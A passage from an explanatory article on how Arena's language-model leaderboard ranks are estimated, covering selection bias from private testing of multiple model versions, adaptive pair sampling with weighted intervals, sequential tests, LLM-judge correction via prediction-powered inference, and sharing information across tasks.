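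In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that real differences between versions are not a problem, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. This is a fair point about the published score, which correctly describes a better version. It is less convincing as a defence of the comparison between companies, because the leaderboard then compares one company's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt.

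New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the original votes stay in the fit, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000 new votes. If Arena discarded the original votes, the bias would disappear immediately, but the score would be less precise at first.

#### Two entries for the same model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the effect on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise.

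Both sides are right about this result. The gap was only about 1.1 standard errors, so it is not evidence of a fault in the scoring. But a developer who can publish whichever of two copies scores higher still gains about 6 points on average from noise this large. A rank confidence set built for a single entry does not account for that selection.

The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but is not strong evidence of one.

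#### Changes to the rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a fixed number of tests, such as three at a time. In its reply, Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the developer's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes.

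The current policy applies more widely but is less specific. Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Developers can still test several versions privately, as they could under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, so selection remains possible before a release. It is not possible afterwards, because developers cannot stop the testing of a public model and Arena will publish its score.

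The ranked model may also differ from the one people can use. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customized for human preference. More votes on that version would not have measured preferences for the public one, which Arena then added. By the end of April 2026, Arena required developers who wanted a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical.

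#### Training on Arena's prompts

Testing also gives developers prompts from Arena's visitors, which they can use for training. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Its accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

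If the gain carried over, the model's higher rank on Arena would be correct, because visitors would prefer its answers. More votes would confirm that rank but would not show whether the model had improved at anything else.

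## How more ranks can be resolved

More votes shrink the sampling error that makes rank sets wide, but they cannot correct the errors described in the previous section. Several methods shrink sampling error faster, each by relying on an extra assumption. These methods are most needed on specialised leaderboards. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 had possible ranks from 1 to 29, and that the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

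### Choosing which models people compare

A vote between two closely matched models is hard to predict, so its result carries more information about the gap between them than the result of a lopsided contest. Let $p$ be the leader's win probability. A small change in the utility gap changes $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, and the variance of a single vote is also $p(1-p)$. The information in one vote is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

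$$I=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when the favourite wins 95% of the time, so a vote between evenly matched models gives about as much information as five votes on the lopsided pair.

Comparing two models directly can reduce the number of votes needed by more than avoiding lopsided contests does. In the earlier example from January 2024, the 16,000 votes involving A or B measured the gap between them only as precisely as 4,000 direct votes would have. If all 16,000 votes had been between A and B, the standard error would have halved, from 5.5 points to 2.7.

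That saving depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. If it is wrong, a model's true rank depends on its record against every other model. With 45 nearly equal models, the gap between A and B depends on 87 win rates, and their record against each other supplies only about 2% of the total weight, so even unlimited direct votes would leave the other 98% uncertain. Someone who does not want to rely on the formula therefore has to spread A's and B's votes over many opponents.

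#### Arena's sampling rules

The original rule by Chiang and colleagues chose each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval for that pair's win rate:

$$P(a)\propto\sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $v_a$ is the estimated variance for pair $a$, and $n_a$ is the number of votes it already has. The rule gives more battles to pairs with few votes or unpredictable results. In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a chosen precision, while random sampling needed 6,800, or 54% more. To estimate the scores, the rule needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200, only 5% more. Ranks depend on the scores, so the 5% difference is the relevant one for resolving ranks.

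The rule also spreads votes more evenly than its purpose suggests, because a pair's priority falls quickly as its votes accumulate. If $v_a$ is $p(1-p)$, as in the version Sargent and colleagues test, an evenly matched pair eventually gets only about 25% more votes than a pair 400 points apart.

Arena's current policy does not mention this formula. Giving extra battles to leading models produces more close contests near the top, but Arena does not promise to favour pairs whose order is unresolved. It guarantees only that at least a fifth of battles will be between two publicly available models.

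A rule for choosing pairs can do better if it targets a particular question. Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 battles among ten models to find the best one. After each battle, their rule recalculated the rank sets. Nine times out of ten, it then chose a pair with at least one model that had not yet been confirmed or ruled out as the best. This identified the best model and ruled out the other nine in 52% of runs, compared with 38% when every pair was equally likely. The unresolved models could face any opponent, so they were still compared with the full set of models.

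### Keeping the intervals valid

When a platform chooses pairs based on earlier votes, ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong, because an unweighted fit gives frequently compared pairs too much influence. The inverse-probability weights described earlier correct this if they use each pair's chance of selection at the time the platform chose it.

In Sargent and colleagues' main simulation, 90% of battles were between models in the current top five, and the rest were between random pairs from all ten models. If the top five stayed the same, each pair within it would get about 920 of the 10,000 votes, and every other pair about 22. A vote on a rarer pair therefore has to count about 40 times as much as a vote on a top-five pair.

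The next table shows how well intervals for the 45 score gaps worked under four sampling rules. The intervals were meant to contain the true gap 90% of the time, and the figures are for whichever gap had the worst-performing intervals.

| Sampling rule | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| More battles for pairs with closer scores | 50% | 87% |
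| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| More battles for leading models | 72% | 88% |

The weighted intervals worked about as well as intended. Each figure is the lowest of 45 estimates from 1,000 runs, so it would be about 88% by chance even if every interval had exactly 90% coverage. Arena's weighting matters because the last rule resembles Arena's current practice.

Weighting requires that every pair keep some minimum chance of selection, that the selection probabilities settle over time, and that the platform choose each pair before seeing the vote. It also assumes that neither the mix of prompts nor people's preferences change. Pairs that the platform compares less often get larger weights, which add noise and widen the intervals.

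#### Stopping when a lead appears

Even with weighting, checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as a lead looks significant raises the risk of a false claim. The guarantee from Sargent and colleagues applies only at a time chosen in advance. For two equal models and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, 20 equally spaced checks raise the risk from 5% to about 25%, and with unlimited checks, a false lead is certain to appear eventually.

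Sequential tests let analysts check the results repeatedly. A common way to build one is to treat the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets at even odds that model A will beat model B in each vote. If the models are equal, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Analysts can therefore check after every vote and declare A better once the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false claim.

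*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) extends sequential testing from one pair to a whole ranking. Its data come from robot policies (programs that control a robot's movements), not language models. The method divides a total error allowance, here 10%, among all the pairs. Once a pair is resolved, its share passes to the unresolved pairs, as in Holm's procedure. The next trial is more likely to go to a policy in an unresolved pair with a large share. The evaluator can stop at any time and receive a partial order, which also includes any pairs whose order follows from the resolved ones.

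An evaluator can also start with guesses, for example from a computer simulation, about which pairs will be easy to separate. Bad guesses may waste trials but do not invalidate the result. In a towel-folding test, good guesses reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

With seven policies and 5,106 trials, AnyRank placed five policies above a sixth and all six above the seventh, but left the order of the top five unresolved. A standard Bradley-Terry fit ranked all seven. Between 2,450 and 5,106 trials, that fit reversed the order of two pairs of adjacent policies, both of which AnyRank had left unresolved. A disagreement between the methods is not necessarily a Bradley-Terry error, because the Bradley-Terry fit used people's preferences while AnyRank used scores for progress on the task.

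AnyRank resolved all the pairs among four policies with about half as many trials as a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction. In artificial data, it needed 8% fewer trials than that test for five policies and 37% fewer for ten. With 20 policies, AnyRank resolved 185 of the 190 pairs after about 57,000 trials.

Arena could not use these tests unchanged, because AnyRank compares two policies by their own task scores, while the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores also depends on votes about other models. Sargent and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Gu and co-authors that provides sequential rankings of language models from adaptively chosen comparisons.

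### Adding judgements by language models

Language models can judge pairs of answers more cheaply than people can, but their judgments differ from people's. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human votes to correct for this difference.

Suppose a machine judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers A 62% of the time. People also vote on a separate random sample of 500 prompts, where the judge prefers A 61% of the time and people prefer A 55% of the time. On those prompts, the judge overstates A's win rate by 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's 62% gives an estimate of 56% for A's win rate among people.

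In general, let $f$ be the judge's vote and $y$ the human vote, with $N$ prompts in the large sample and $n$ in the small one. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(y_k-\lambda f_k)$$

The first term is the machine's result, and the second is the correction. The weight $\lambda$, which was 1 in the example, controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. At 0, the estimate uses only human votes. The judge's average bias cancels between the two terms at any weight, as long as both samples of prompts come from the same population.

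The variance falls because the correction varies less than the human votes do. If the large sample is big enough and $\lambda$ is set to its best value, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times what it would be with human votes alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's votes and people's. In an even contest, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5. This reduces the variance by a quarter, as much as collecting a third more human votes would.

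If an LLM judge often agrees with people when one model is clearly better, that is only weak evidence that it will help rank closely matched models. Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with Arena's visitors on 75.6% of votes in each of two contests involving GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo's win rates among visitors in those contests were 76% and 81%, so a judge that always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with them about as often.

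#### The first test on Arena votes

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, were the first to build rank sets this way. They ranked 12 models by average win rate against the others, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Each of their 1,000 trials used 6,336 comparisons from Arena, all with machine judgements. The combined method also used the human votes on 990 of them, or 15 for each pair of models. They used the rank sets from all 6,336 human votes as the reference.

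When GPT-4 was the only judge, the position that appeared most often in a model's rank sets differed from the reference for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to three. With GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the combined method also balanced narrow sets and agreement with the reference better than the 990 human votes alone. Chatzi and colleagues report no such benefit for GPT-3.5.

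The true ranks were unknown, so this test could not measure coverage. The reference also included the same 990 human votes, which made agreement with it easier.

Chatzi and colleagues' method of allowing for multiple comparisons made the rank sets wider than necessary. They drew one joint confidence region around all 12 win rates, so two models' win rates must differ by about 4.6 standard errors for their order to be resolved at the 95% level. Simultaneous intervals for the differences require about 3.3 standard errors if the win rates are equally precise. The stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of votes needed, which can outweigh the gain from using the judge.

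#### Adaptively collected votes

The November 2026 method by Sargent and colleagues uses the narrower simultaneous intervals and also works when the platform chooses pairs based on earlier votes. It divides each human correction by the probability that the pair was selected. It can also weight the judge differently for each pair, so the judge has less influence on pairs where it predicts people's votes poorly.

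They tested it on ten models with 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 additional prompts that had only machine judgements. Most battles were between models in the current top five. The table compares weighted human votes with and without the judge, and its errors and intervals are converted to Arena points.

| Result | Human votes only | Human votes and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a score | 18 points | 15 points |
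| Average width of a score interval | 59 points | 48 points |
| Average width of a rank set | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Runs with the whole order correct | 28.6% | 35.7% |

Adding the judge had about the same effect as collecting 55% more human votes, but it narrowed the rank sets by only 10%, because a narrower interval changes a rank set only if it resolves another pair of models. The judge helped more with some specific questions. When the sampling rule was designed to identify the best model, adding the judge raised the success rate from 52% to 74%.

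Coverage for the 45 gaps stayed at 87–88% under all four sampling rules. Chatzi and colleagues used a version of prediction-powered inference that assumes pair selection does not depend on earlier votes. Its worst coverage was 86% under Arena's 2024 rule, 17% when leading models got extra battles, and 0% under the other two rules. Using only the judge gave a worst coverage of 0% under every rule.

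The size of the gain is less certain for real voters, because Sargent and colleagues simulated the human votes with a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. They also tuned the judge on other votes from the same reward model. Machine judges may agree with a reward model more than with people. A worse judge would reduce the gain, but in large samples the method should still be about as precise as human votes alone.

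Human votes remain necessary even with a good judge. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's votes are noisy and a pair's chance of being selected falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate. With a good judge, however, a platform can compare expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models, this cut costs by 41% without losing precision when the judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true win probabilities, but by only 14% when the correlation was 0.71.

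### Sharing information between tasks

Sharing information between tasks can narrow their wide rank sets. The contextual model described earlier does this by assuming that the effects of tags add up. *Low Rank for Rank* instead assumes that a few underlying abilities explain the scores on every task.

With three abilities, model $m$ has the following utility on task $t$:

$$\theta_{t,m}=a_{t1}b_{m1}+a_{t2}b_{m2}+a_{t3}b_{m3}$$

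The numbers $b_{m1}$, $b_{m2}$ and $b_{m3}$ describe the model's abilities, and the $a$ values describe how much each ability matters for the task. The fit estimates both from the votes, and the abilities need not correspond to named skills. For 30 models and ten tasks, separate Bradley-Terry fits for each task estimate 290 independent differences, while this formula has 108 free values. Votes on coding can therefore improve the estimate of a model's maths score if the two tasks depend on similar abilities.

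The method first roughly estimates this structure from all the tasks together, then refines each model's abilities and each task's weights. Next, it reduces the bias from this fit and calculates intervals for the gaps. It then counts resolved pairs in the usual way.

*Low Rank for Rank* tested this on 81,150 Arena votes, using random subsets to simulate a leaderboard with less data. The table gives the average width of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank sets among 30 models. The sets for all ten tasks use a stricter threshold, intended to make all ten correct at the same time.

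| Share of votes used | Maths, separate fit | Maths, shared fit | All ten tasks, separate fits | All ten tasks, shared fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 16.3 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 12.1 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 6.1 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

For all ten tasks, sharing information narrowed the sets about as much as doubling the number of votes. With the full dataset, sharing settled in 87% of cases whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten, compared with 61% for separate fits. For maths alone, sharing narrowed the set when votes were scarce but widened it slightly when all the votes were available.

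Sharing also improved the estimated top five when votes were scarce. With a tenth of the data, an average of 36% of the models in the estimated top five did not belong there with sharing, compared with 43% with separate fits. With half the data, separate fits did slightly better, at 20% compared with 22%. The test favours separate fits, because the "true" top five came from separate fits to the full dataset.

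The same choice of reference makes it hard to judge whether the shared sets have the right coverage. With all the data, a separate fit automatically agrees with the reference. The shared sets for all ten tasks contained the reference rank 95.8% of the time when each task was counted separately, so the chance that all ten sets were right at once could have been well below the intended 95%. Some of the misses may be errors in the reference, but others may come from assuming only three abilities.

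Three abilities accounted for more than 94% of the squared variation in the reference scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 60 points, the remaining 6% would correspond to errors of about 15 points. Some of this remainder is sampling noise, which the method is right to remove. But any real differences in it would be large enough to reverse the order of many neighbouring models, and the rank sets do not account for them.

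Sharing information cannot make up for a severe shortage of votes. In a simulation with 50 models and 50 tasks, where the assumption was exactly true, rank sets based on 16,000 votes still averaged 37 positions wide, compared with 45 for separate fits.

### What remains unresolved

No valid method can reliably resolve an exact tie, and even better methods can leave near-ties unresolved, because the number of votes needed rises with the inverse square of the gap. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, two models whose scores each have a standard error of 2.7 points must be about 19 points apart to be resolved in a comparison of all 420 models. A judge that adds as much precision as 55% more votes would lower that to about 15 points, and a method equivalent to doubling the votes would lower it to about 13. The models from 32nd to 50th place are within 9 points of one another, so even then,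 every pair of them would remain unresolved. A user with an indifference margin of 10 points would have little reason to separate them.

Collecting enough votes can take longer than a model stays current. Muse Spark 1.3 had about 20,500 votes on 22 October 2026 and gained roughly 260 a day from then to mid-November. Suppose two models that were truly 5 points apart each started with Muse Spark's October vote count and precision and gained votes at the same rate. Their gap would reach 1.96 standard errors after about three months, and the threshold for comparing all 420 models after nearly three years.

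LMSYS (2024) acknowledged this problem when explaining why it could not include every model and would retire old ones. Arena can still retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, and it requires developers to keep a listed model available for only 30 days after launch. Two models that are 5 points apart may therefore both leave the platform before their order is resolved.
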